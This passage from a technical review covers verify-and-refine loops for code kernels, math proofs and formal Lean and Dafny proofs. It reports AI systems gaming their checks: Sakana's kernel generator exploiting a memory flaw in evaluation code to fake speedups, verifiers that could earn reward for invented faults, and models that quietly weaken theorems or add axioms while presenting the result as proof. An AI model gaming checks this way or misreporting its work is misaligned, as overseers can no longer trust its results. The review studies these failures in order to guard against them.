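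An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average gain, so a single check of this size can't show whether a typical run helped. With 128 fresh questions the error was 4.4 points, and detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The small check is not a worthwhile correction for loops that already select on 256 questions, because their own reports were typically off by only 4.7 points.

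A loop can also correct its report without extra answers by estimating h from its records and shrinking each measured gain accordingly. This removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was 10.7 points, because the method cannot detect luck that all the rewrites share.

#### Can the same scores select and evaluate?

Fresh questions cost money, so it would be convenient to estimate the winner's true quality from the scores that selected it. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) consider a noisy judge that scores each candidate K times, and a system that selects the candidate with the highest average over J scores. They prove that an unbiased estimate of the selected candidate's expected score exists if and only if J is smaller than K.

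With three scores per candidate, for instance, the system can select a winner using the first two and evaluate it using the third. Repeating this with each score held out in turn and averaging the three results uses all the data, but it measures how well selection works with two scores. If the system selects using all three, no estimate calculated from those scores is unbiased for every possible set of candidates.

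The simplest case shows why. Suppose a judge gives each of two candidates a single pass or fail, with pass probabilities p and q, and the system picks one at random if they tie. The expected quality of its choice is

(p + q)/2 + (p − q)²/2

This expression contains p², the chance that the same candidate passes twice, which cannot be estimated from one verdict per candidate. In general, evaluating a choice based on J scores requires J + 1 scores. One new score for the winner is therefore enough to remove the bias, although a single score is very imprecise.

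Removing bias can also make an estimate less accurate, because each step then has less data. In Shah and Li's simulations, reusing the scores gave a smaller average squared error in all nine settings where two candidates tied for best.

The proof assumes that repeated scores are independent, but language models acting as judges often make the same mistake each time they score a candidate. All the tests used synthetic scores. When the scores for the same candidate had a correlation of 0.4, the estimate was too high by about a third of the typical error in one score.

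### Checking a change on several benchmarks

A loop can also require that a change do no harm elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used such a loop to improve Veritas, the system that writes verifiers, over 32 rounds. In each round, they or a model proposed an edit to the system, and an automatic filter rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark. The loop then measured whether the edited system's verifiers agreed better with the official verdicts on validation tasks from four benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks had only 19 and 42 validation tasks, so chance could easily affect the result.

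The acceptance rule became stricter over time:

- In rounds 1 to 11, average agreement had to rise, no benchmark could get worse, and the edit had to pass the loop's regression checks. Two edits were good enough.
- In rounds 12 to 25, the researchers could adopt an edit for a single benchmark if the improvement exceeded the usual variation between runs and a second run confirmed it. They kept two, for one benchmark each.
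- In rounds 26 to 32, an edit had to pass a significance test, improve agreement again in a second run, and pass the test on both runs combined. None did.

A rise in average agreement with no benchmark getting worse is limited evidence of a real improvement, because it can happen by chance. If an edit had no effect and each of four benchmarks were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise about once in 16 attempts. Over 11 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 50 percent, before applying the other regression checks.

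Only the two edits from the first phase apply to every benchmark. They told the system to use the loosest check that works and to test its output before finishing. They may well be useful, but the researchers did not test them separately. The researchers also changed the rule and the kind of edit at the same time, so it is unclear whether the final rule was too strict or the last seven edits were no good.

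### When the best candidate exploits the scorer

Fresh questions and repeated scoring help catch a candidate that scored best by luck, but not one that exploits a fault in the scoring program, because it will get the same false score every time.

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The system selected kernels for speed. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

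Outside users soon tested the kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025). Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, found a subtle error in the code and noted that Sakana's two timing runs had given wildly different results, which should have been a warning.

Sakana then published a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company wrote that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the real speedups closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to a Nikkei Asia report listed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100 percent speedup makes a kernel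 twice as fast, compared with the originally claimed maximum of 100 times.

Selecting the fastest kernel makes such faults much more damaging. Suppose one kernel in 100 skips the real work and appears 100 times faster, while the best correct kernel is twice as fast. A batch of 100 then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one kernel that skips the work, and whenever it does, such a kernel is selected. A larger search or a generator that learns from earlier winners makes this more likely.

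Later evaluations tried to close the loopholes and check the highest-scoring code more closely. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a standard benchmark, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* scores the optimised code on realistic tasks that the agent could not see.

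*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) added a review to the selection process when it used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison. For each of 59 problems, the review started with the fastest kernel that had passed the correctness check. If the review found that it gamed the test or relied only on PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and moved to the next fastest, until one passed or none remained.

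## Mathematical proofs checked by a language model

A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose can't be run and timed like a kernel. Unless someone translates it into the language of a proof checker such as Lean, the verifier has to be a language model that reads the argument and looks for mistakes. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a refinement loop with this kind of verifier for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems. The same model acts as generator and verifier, with a different prompt for each role.

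### From the first proof to the fifth pass

The loop has six steps:

1. The model writes a first proof. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer and asks for a partial result if the model can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its proof and tries to improve it. This mainly gives it more room to think. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per request, and it almost always used them all in step 1.
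3. The verifier goes through the proof step by step and writes a fault report, without trying to fix anything.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes any faults that are not real.
5. The generator corrects the proof. If it disagrees with an item in the report, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The loop then returns to step 3.
6. Before accepting a proof, the loop runs the verifier five times, and the proof must pass every time.

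The fault report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning. For example, a proof might conclude from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0. The verifier then skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as other cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without justifying the swap. The verifier treats the step as true and checks the rest, so one report can list every gap in an otherwise sound proof.

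A major gap that the generator cannot fill invalidates the whole proof. Minor gaps are harder to define, because readers may disagree about whether a passage has a gap or is just concise. If critical errors or major gaps keep appearing, the loop rejects the proof and starts again with a new first proof. Huang and Yang write only that they iterate "a sufficient number of times", so the rejection rule is looser than a fixed iteration limit.

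### Five problems out of six

The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and failed on the sixth with all three. Huang and Yang published the full proofs as their evidence. For comparison, they cite a test by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent competitions, in which each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best one itself. Human graders gave Gemini's chosen proofs 31.6 percent of the marks, Grok's 21.4 percent and GPT-5's 38.1 percent.

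MathArena also ran the loop with Gemini on problems from a 2025 competition for university students. The loop scored 94.5 percent, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7 percent and would have come 92nd. Huang and Yang had released their code before the competition, so they could not have tuned it to these problems.

Neither comparison separates the effect of the loop from the effect of its extra computation. Huang and Yang repeated the procedure until it produced a proof they could accept, and each run included a second draft, several fault reports and revisions, and the final five checks. They give no total to compare with the 32 attempts. In their first experiments, they also told Gemini to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another, and solving them without these hints took more computation. For the university competition,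 the baseline was the model without any of these steps.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which Google DeepMind tested two systems that use the same base model. In Aletheia, a generator, a verifier and a reviser take turns until the verifier approves a proof or the attempts reach a preset limit. Deep Think explores many ideas in parallel. On 30 olympiad-level problems marked by experts, Aletheia scored 93 percent. Deep Think scored lower at every amount of computation tested, including larger amounts than Aletheia used. At least on contest problems, the loop seems to improve results in a way that more thinking time does not.

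### Why five passes are not five independent checks

Huang and Yang did not measure their verifier's error rate. They report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. Extra runs can catch errors the verifier misses by chance, but not errors it misses every time.

Suppose the verifier passes 20 percent of wrong proofs. If its five verdicts were independent, a wrong proof would pass all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent. If the verifier makes the same mistake in every run, the probability stays at 20 percent.

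The truth probably lies between the two. Suppose 10 percent of wrong proofs contain a fault that this model never detects, and each of the others has an 11 percent chance of passing a single check. About 20 percent of wrong proofs would still pass one check, but 10 percent would pass all five, over 300 times the figure for independent checks. Almost all of those would contain a fault the model never detects, so more checks would hardly help. Code verifiers from the same model family have the same problem, because their errors overlap.

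Requiring five passes also makes false rejections more common. If a correct proof has an independent 0.8 probability of passing each check, it passes all five only 33 percent of the time. The optional review of the fault report can reduce these false rejections.

### Measured error rates

The newest detailed measurements come from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers collected 888 proofs that models had written for university-level problems, from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors. Eleven models then judged the same proofs. The last column gives each verifier's discrimination J, where 1 is perfect.

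| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 0.34 |

Skill at writing proofs does not guarantee skill at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 was second-best of the eleven models at proving the undergraduate problems, but it accepted more wrong proofs than any of the others.

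These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary proofs because the researchers chose cases that are hard to judge. They had a smaller model check each proof several times and kept the ones on which its verdicts varied. This probably also removed wrong proofs that the smaller model passed every time, which repeated checks cannot catch. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained accepts a proof only if all eight of its passes agree, and it clearly beat GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. If they chose those proofs in the same way, the result may overstate how much repeated checks help.

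A verifier can also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the wrong proofs, but only 55.1 percent were both rejected and given an analysis that matched the experts'. In a loop, the verifier's feedback on the other 18 percent would lead the generator to repair the wrong thing.

### Training a verifier to report real faults

The Chinese company DeepSeek met the same problem when it trained a verifier for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Experts had scored the training proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier had to list each proof's faults and predict its score, and its reward depended on how close the prediction was to the experts' score. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while listing faults that did not exist.

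The researchers closed this loophole by adding a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score, and making its rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so the rise may partly reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are more accurate.

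They then trained a generator to write a proof and then assess it. About three quarters of the reward depended on the proof's score and the rest on the accuracy of the assessment. Before this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

In the refinement test, the generator received its last proof and assessment and tried again, until it gave its proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Shao and colleagues ran this 32 times on each of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 olympiad. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. However, they scored the proofs with their own final verifier and had trained the generator to satisfy verifiers from the same line, so the rise is weaker evidence of correctness than a held-out check would give.

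Experts marked the results of a larger search, which starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. In each round, the system takes the 64 best-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight reports from its checks, preferring those that found faults, and writes 512 revised proofs. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. The proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed the 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs, so passing every check was a good sign that a proof of a contest problem was correct.

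### What experts found in accepted proofs

Open research problems are a harder test, because most are beyond the generator and nearly every candidate is wrong. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The loop returned 212 proofs that its verifier considered potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, had mathematicians check them all. Twelve were too ambiguous to judge, and the other 200 divided as follows:

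| Experts' verdict | Proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature and four appeared to be new. The researchers considered none of the four substantial enough for a research paper.

A verifier can produce such figures without being especially poor. If the loop had no correct candidate for any of the 488 problems on which it returned nothing, it accepted an incorrect proof for 137 of 625 problems, or 22 percent. As with programs accepted by weak tests, false acceptances outnumbered correct proofs, here by about two to one, because so few candidates were correct. Accepted proofs were much more reliable with a later base model and easier problems. On doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned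 proofs for fewer than 60 percent, and more than 82 percent of those proofs were correct.

Two newer versions of Aletheia took part in FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that both versions returned proofs for the same six problems and none for the other four. A majority of the experts consulted judged four of the first version's proofs and five of the second's correct, nine of the 12 in total. The reported result of six problems solved counts the better proof for each problem, which the researchers chose using their own expertise.

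These proofs had also passed a final review by a language model. The review blocked a proof that the second version wrote for a seventh problem. It classified the first version's proof of Problem 7 as fixable, and the system revised it, but experts still found a critical flaw. The proof used a rule about the shapes of spaces that holds only under finiteness conditions, without showing that those conditions were met.

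#### When experts disagree

Five of seven experts accepted the second version's proof of Problem 8. None of the seven reported an error, but they disagreed over whether some steps that were only sketched needed more than minor revision. A similar dispute arose over Aletheia's proof of Erdős problem 1051, in which one step rested on the phrase "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four mathematicians found this acceptable and a fifth found it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The researchers used a proof from another run instead.

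Even specialists thus disagree about where concise writing becomes a justification gap, so a verifier that agrees with one expert will sometimes be wrong by another's standard. This limits how precisely anyone can measure false acceptances and false rejections. This uncertainty matters little for the 137 flawed Erdős proofs, whose faults were fundamental.

### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

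The 50 correct proofs that missed the intended question also count as false acceptances. Feng and colleagues observe that Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that nobody intended it, and compare this to reward hacking. In their study of the Erdős problems, they attribute the misreadings more to the questions. Some terms had several valid meanings, and Aletheia had not received the definitions on the database's website. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had stated the problem wrongly. A fuller prompt would have prevented some of these misreadings, but a verifier that receives the same ambiguous question cannot be relied on to catch them.

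*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that models altered the problems they were given. A model might add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, and then present the result as a proof of the original theorem. For example, if the task is to prove a statement for every whole number and the proof covers only even ones, each step may still be correct, and a verifier that checks only the steps will then pass it.

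An and colleagues list six other ways in which models fail at research proofs:

- The verifier sees the generator's reasoning and is inclined to accept it.
- The proof cites theorems that do not exist or misstates real ones.
- It covers the easy steps in detail and dismisses the hard one with a word like "clearly".
- The generator abandons its plan at the first difficulty.
- A verifier with too many things to check misses serious faults.
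- A single model brings the same blind spots to every role.

#### Dividing up the checks

Their system, QED, therefore splits verification into two stages. The first compares the theorem the proof claims to establish with the original problem, word by word, and any discrepancy is an automatic failure. It also checks that the proof is complete, that each cited source exists and contains the stated theorem, and that the parts of the argument together prove the main claim. A second verifier checks the reasoning step by step only if the proof passes the first stage. The generator has to mark its hardest original steps and write them out in full so that the verifier can check them most closely.

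For harder problems, QED also separates planning from proving. When a proof fails, one agent decides whether to revise the proof, change the plan or start again with a new plan. Each option has its own limit, such as three proofs for each version of a plan.

The researchers tested the system on two probability problems with some of these parts removed. Without the marked steps, the generator worked out an easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes. The researchers did not test the system without the comparison of problem statements or with all the checks merged into one, so the argument for dividing the checks rests mainly on what they observed while building the system.

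*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compares two verifiers on 21 FirstProof proofs that experts had already judged. The first read each proof as a whole and caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. The second checked one step at a time and had to write out missing details and name a source for every outside theorem. It rejected all ten invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones. One of those three relied on a certain group being "linear", which specialists take for granted but the verifier did not assume. With only ten invalid proofs in the test, its true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

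An and colleagues tried QED on 18 research projects that experts had proposed, and it solved five. With GPT-5.5, its verifier examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which experts upheld. If the 17 were independent, up to 16 percent of accepted proofs could still be wrong in the long run, but they probably are not independent, since so few projects produced a solution. The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but that figure is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. Calculating the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepts would require expert verdicts on the 197 rejected candidates too, as would counting the correct proofs it rejected.

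Even so, 17 out of 17 is far better than the 63 out of 200 in the Erdős study. QED used newer models and stricter checks, and experts proposed its problems directly, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Most of QED's successful runs used the same model in every role, which the researchers warn against.

Experts have not kept up with the supply of proofs to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and about half were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). They include solutions to many of the open Erdős problems on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, so Aletheia's four new solutions no longer show what models can do. In a Lean community discussion (2026), Joseph Myers argued that systems which formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed Erdős proofs from the 63 correct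 ones. Formalising would help much less with the 50 that answered an unintended question, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem.

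## Programs and proofs checked by formal tools

A formal verifier checks a proof or a program against a statement written in a formal language. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier. The programmer specifies what each routine must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code does it for every permitted input, not just those in a test suite.

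A correctly working tool passes only proofs and programs that satisfy the formal statement. False acceptances relative to that statement are therefore rare, and come from bugs in the tool or loopholes such as adding a convenient axiom. False rejections are still possible, because the tool may run out of time on a correct program or need extra hints to verify it. The damage rate from the repair equation matters much less here, since the loop can stop once the tool accepts an output instead of revising it.

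### Four stages and the 4/δ bound

The loop still needs a limit on how long it runs. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) modelled a pipeline that produces formally verified software in four stages. A language model writes the code, the code has to compile, the model supplies extra facts about the program's loops, and a solver tries to prove the program correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the pipeline retries the same stage after a failure.

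Let m be the average number of attempts that one stage takes. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and leaves the pipeline where it was, so

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m

This gives m = 1/δ, and four stages in a row take 4/δ attempts on average. With δ = 0.5, that is two attempts per stage and eight in total.

Despite the paper's title, 4/δ is the mean number of attempts in this model, not a maximum. A run finishes within k attempts if at least four of them succeed. With δ = 0.5 and k = 8, the chance of three or fewer successes is (1 + 8 + 28 + 56)/256, or 36 percent. An iteration limit equal to the mean would therefore abandon more than a third of the runs, all of which would have succeeded with more attempts.

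| δ | Mean attempts | Runs finished within the mean | Limit needed for 95% | Limit needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 58% | 24 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 64% | 13 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 74% | 7 | 9 |

Dantas and colleagues recommend the mean as a guide for setting timeouts. Their formula for the chance that a run exceeds k attempts, a constant times (1 − δ)^k, is wrong. At δ = 0.5 and k = 13, it gives about 0.1 percent, while the true figure in their model is 4.6 percent. The formula leaves out the many ways in which up to three successes can be spread over 13 attempts.

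Another passage gives the mean as 4/δ − 3, which is 5 instead of 8 at δ = 0.5. This formula would give the average number of programs written if each program could pass several stages before failing one.

### Simulated attempts and real ones

The paper reports 90,000 trials in which every run succeeded and the averages matched 4/δ almost exactly. The trials used no language model. For each one, the researchers added up four random waiting times drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, and all 90,000 trials took about a tenth of a second. The match confirms the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that real models behave this way, which the researchers leave to future work to test.

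The theorem requires δ, the chance of success on one task, to be above zero. A model may have no chance on a hard task, in which case no limit on attempts is high enough. To support their range of values for δ, the researchers list published success rates between 36 and 88 percent, such as 54.3 percent for GPT-4 repairing security flaws, but those rates are averages over many tasks. If a model always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is 50 percent and extra attempts gain nothing.

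The model also gives every stage the same δ. If the four chances are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean number of attempts is 13.3, but the formula gives only 5.7 when δ is set to their average, 0.7.

Another assumption is that the pipeline never loses a completed stage, but a change made to satisfy the solver can stop the code from compiling. In the worst case, every failure sends the pipeline back to the first stage, so it needs four successes in a row, which takes 30 attempts on average at δ = 0.5. Real pipelines probably take between 8 and 30 attempts, and restoring the last version that compiled would keep them closer to 8.

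Finally, the attempts have to be independent, so that earlier failures do not affect the next try.

### Loop invariants in Dafny

The third stage requires loop invariants, which are statements that are true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Suppose a program goes through a list and copies the items that match a filter, using a counter to track its position. One invariant is that the counter is at least 0 and at most the length of the list. Another is that every item copied so far matches the filter. When the loop ends, the second invariant shows that every item in the result matches the filter.

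If a model writes a loop invariant saying the counter is "less than the length" of the list instead of "at most the length", Dafny reports two errors. The invariant may be false at the start, because the list could be empty, and it is false after the last pass, when the counter equals the length.

King and Koutavas (*Learning from Mutants*, November 2026) removed the invariants from 472 Dafny programs and had small language models write new ones. After a failed attempt, the model received the program, its latest invariants and Dafny's errors, and proposed a complete new set. The researchers allowed either one attempt per routine or up to five. They also fine-tuned the models on deliberately broken versions of correct invariants, each paired with Dafny's errors and the correct original.

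| Model | Programs verified, one attempt | Programs verified, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B with reasoning switched on | 26.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best fine-tuned version | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 53.6% | 54.4% |

Extra attempts helped every model, but fine-tuning helped far more, and the fine-tuned models gained little from extra attempts. The results were far below what independent attempts would produce. If every program had the same 53.6 percent chance on each attempt, the fine-tuned Qwen would verify about 98 percent of them within five attempts. For the original Gemma, the same calculation gives 34 percent, twice the actual figure.

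This is probably mainly because the easy programs drop out first, as in other loops. King and Koutavas add that each training example contained a single repair, so the models were never trained to make progress over several rounds. It may also have mattered that the models always produced their most likely output, so one that proposed the same invariants twice in a row would receive an identical prompt and repeat itself until the limit.

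Models could add only invariants, so they could not pass by weakening the specification. The study may have rejected some correct answers, however, because it counted any check that took longer than 30 seconds as a failure.

### Repairing a proof or starting again

A failed attempt can also make the next one worse. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave two models up to 64 attempts at difficult Lean problems, with 11 problems per model and ten runs for each. In one version, the prompt contained the recent failed proofs and Lean's error messages, while in the other, every attempt started fresh.

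| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44.5% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 24.5% | 75.3% |

The difference for Qwen could be due to chance, but the one for DeepSeek is far too large for that. Repair also used more than 9,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with fewer than 150.

Copying seems to explain much of the problem. In a separate test with a single round of retries, the researchers showed each model its own failed proof without the error message. DeepSeek's model copied the proof in 61 percent of its answers and Qwen in 17 percent. When the prompt instead contained a failed proof of a different theorem, both copying rates fell below 2 percent and the models' success rates recovered.

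Error messages helped Qwen when the prompt included its failed proof. In four tries per problem, it solved 18 of 167 problems when the prompt included only the failed proof and 40 when it also included the error message. Qwen solved 45 when it was simply asked for a correct proof, with no history.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a 1966 Putnam competition problem for which every correction kept the same faulty chain of intermediate claims, while fresh attempts with the same amount of computation found a valid proof.

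Training a model to use Lean's feedback can make repair more worthwhile. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a model trained this way. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 88.1 percent of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and allowing two rounds of repair raised this to 90.4 percent. But 32 attempts with two repairs each can produce 96 proofs, and the model solved 90.5 percent with 128 attempts and no repair. Repair had a clearer advantage with up to five rounds and a longer context, scoring 92.7 percent. Without repair, the model scored 92.2 percent at both 4,096 and 8,192 attempts. Removing the error messages from the repair prompts lowered the score significantly.

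### Splitting the theorem into parts

If repairs keep failing, a loop can divide the theorem into smaller ones. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, describes a system that does this with a separate limit for each kind of retry:

- up to 10 attempts to translate an informal theorem into Lean
- up to 32 passes at a direct proof, with two corrections in each
- up to six corrections to a plan that splits the theorem
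- up to 20 levels of splitting

A plan consists of intermediate claims, with the word `sorry` in place of each proof. Lean accepts `sorry` with a warning and checks that the claims together imply the theorem. The system then tries to prove each claim in the same way as the original theorem. If it reaches the depth limit, it goes back to an earlier theorem and tries a different split.

A plan can pass Lean's check even if its claims are no easier to prove than the theorem. In the paper's example, the theorem is that there are infinitely many primes, and the last of the plan's five claims is the theorem itself. Lean accepts this plan because a theorem follows from itself, but the split achieves nothing unless the first four claims help prove the fifth. The depth limit keeps the system from splitting a theorem into itself forever.

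Davis reports a score of 90.4 percent on miniF2F without splitting, which is Goedel-Prover-V2's own result. The paper claims that splitting improves this score significantly, but gives no figure because the full benchmark was not finished. It therefore does not measure whether the extra rounds help or where the gains level off.

### A general model with Lean tools

In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose model access to Lean instead of training a specialist model. One agent plans a proof, fills in the steps and checks each with Lean. A second agent compiles the resulting file and accepts it only if there are no errors and no `sorry`. This second check is necessary because the first agent sometimes stops while errors remain or reaches its step limit. A third agent sends a failed proof back for more work until it passes or the number of attempts reaches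 a limit.

In the main tests, the system used Claude Sonnet 4 with at most 200 model calls and 25 minutes per problem. The researchers compared it with the same model writing one proof without tools.

| Problems | One proof without tools | Ax-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 5% | 51% |
| Abstract algebra | 8% | 64% |
| Quantum theory | 40% | 96% |

Access to Lean clearly helped, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the tools, the feedback and a much larger budget. On the hardest competition problems, the system used about 100 tool calls per run. The results include success only at the limit, so they do not show when further calls stopped helping.

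With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a limit of 400 calls, Ax-Prover solved 92 of 660 problems (14 percent) on PutnamBench, a harder set of university competition problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that HOA, an October 2026 workflow using GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all 672 problems in a later version of the set.

HOA also provides a better measurement of how progress levels off. In HOA, one agent works on the proof and another reviews each version and returns its findings. The researchers ran it for 150 hours on 100 mostly research-level Lean problems and compared it with a single agent using the same model. The single agent stopped making progress after about 30 hours, with 34 problems solved, while HOA went on to solve 63. HOA also has a library of previously proved results, so the review may not account for the whole difference.

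The benefit also depends on the model. In provisional results on 50 PutnamBench problems, Kimi K3 solved 4 as a single agent and 47 with the full workflow, while DeepSeek V4 Pro improved only from 4 to 13.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Ax-Prover's final check passes any file that compiles without `sorry`. An agent that can edit the file could, in principle, pass this check without proving the theorem, either by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion or by replacing the theorem with an easier one. Nothing in the paper suggests that Ax-Prover did either, but a loop that rewards any accepted file allows both.

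HOA uses a tool called Comparator to close these loopholes. Comparator starts from a trusted version of the theorem that the agent cannot change, and then:

1. builds the agent's submission in an isolated environment
2. confirms that the submitted theorem matches the trusted one
3. rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list
4. checks the proof with Lean's kernel

Comparator cannot check whether the trusted theorem expresses the original problem correctly, so Zhang and colleagues keep the reviewer, which compares the candidate with the problem's original wording. The reviewer looks for missing cases, misread questions and attempts to game the check. It does not see the first agent's reasoning or conversation history. It also gives the first agent more information to work with than a failed proof check would.

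For physics problems, HOA has to write the formal statement itself, so errors in translation are a greater risk. A reviewer compares each statement with the original text and figures, and rejects any statement that omits a physical law or assumes the answer. The workflow freezes the accepted statement before the proof begins. The researchers did not fully measure how often their reviewers make mistakes.

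### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Language models sometimes change the problem when they write proofs in ordinary prose, and a translation into Lean can also change it. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 143 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers. Their agent translates a theorem into Lean, checks that the translation compiles, reviews whether it preserves the original meaning, and revises it if either check fails.

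With the two models tested, 97 and 99 percent of the Lean translations compiled, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which was not part of the loop, judged only 57 and 62 percent to be both valid Lean and faithful to the original theorem. The agent's own review therefore seems to have passed many translations that the outside judge rejected. That judge can also be wrong, but the gap is large. The loop still did better than Claude Code, a general coding agent, which produced faithful translations for 41 and 29 percent of the theorems with the same models.

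Turing Agent fixes the main statement before it looks for a proof, and a review agent compares the finished proof with the informal argument. The researchers used it on three results from OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts that lacked complete formal proofs. One manuscript's title result covers number systems of every positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0. The theorem Turing Agent verified covers characteristic zero, which includes the rational numbers. Chen and colleagues state this difference, but someone told only that the result had passed Lean could easily think the proof covered the manuscript's main claim.

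Specifications for programs can leave out requirements too. King and Koutavas show a program that copies matching items from a list. Its specification requires only that every item in the result match the filter and come from the original list. The program does copy all the matching items, but the specification does not require it to. A program that always returned an empty list would also meet the specification, and Dafny would be correct to verify it.

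## Protein designs accepted under a limit on false acceptances

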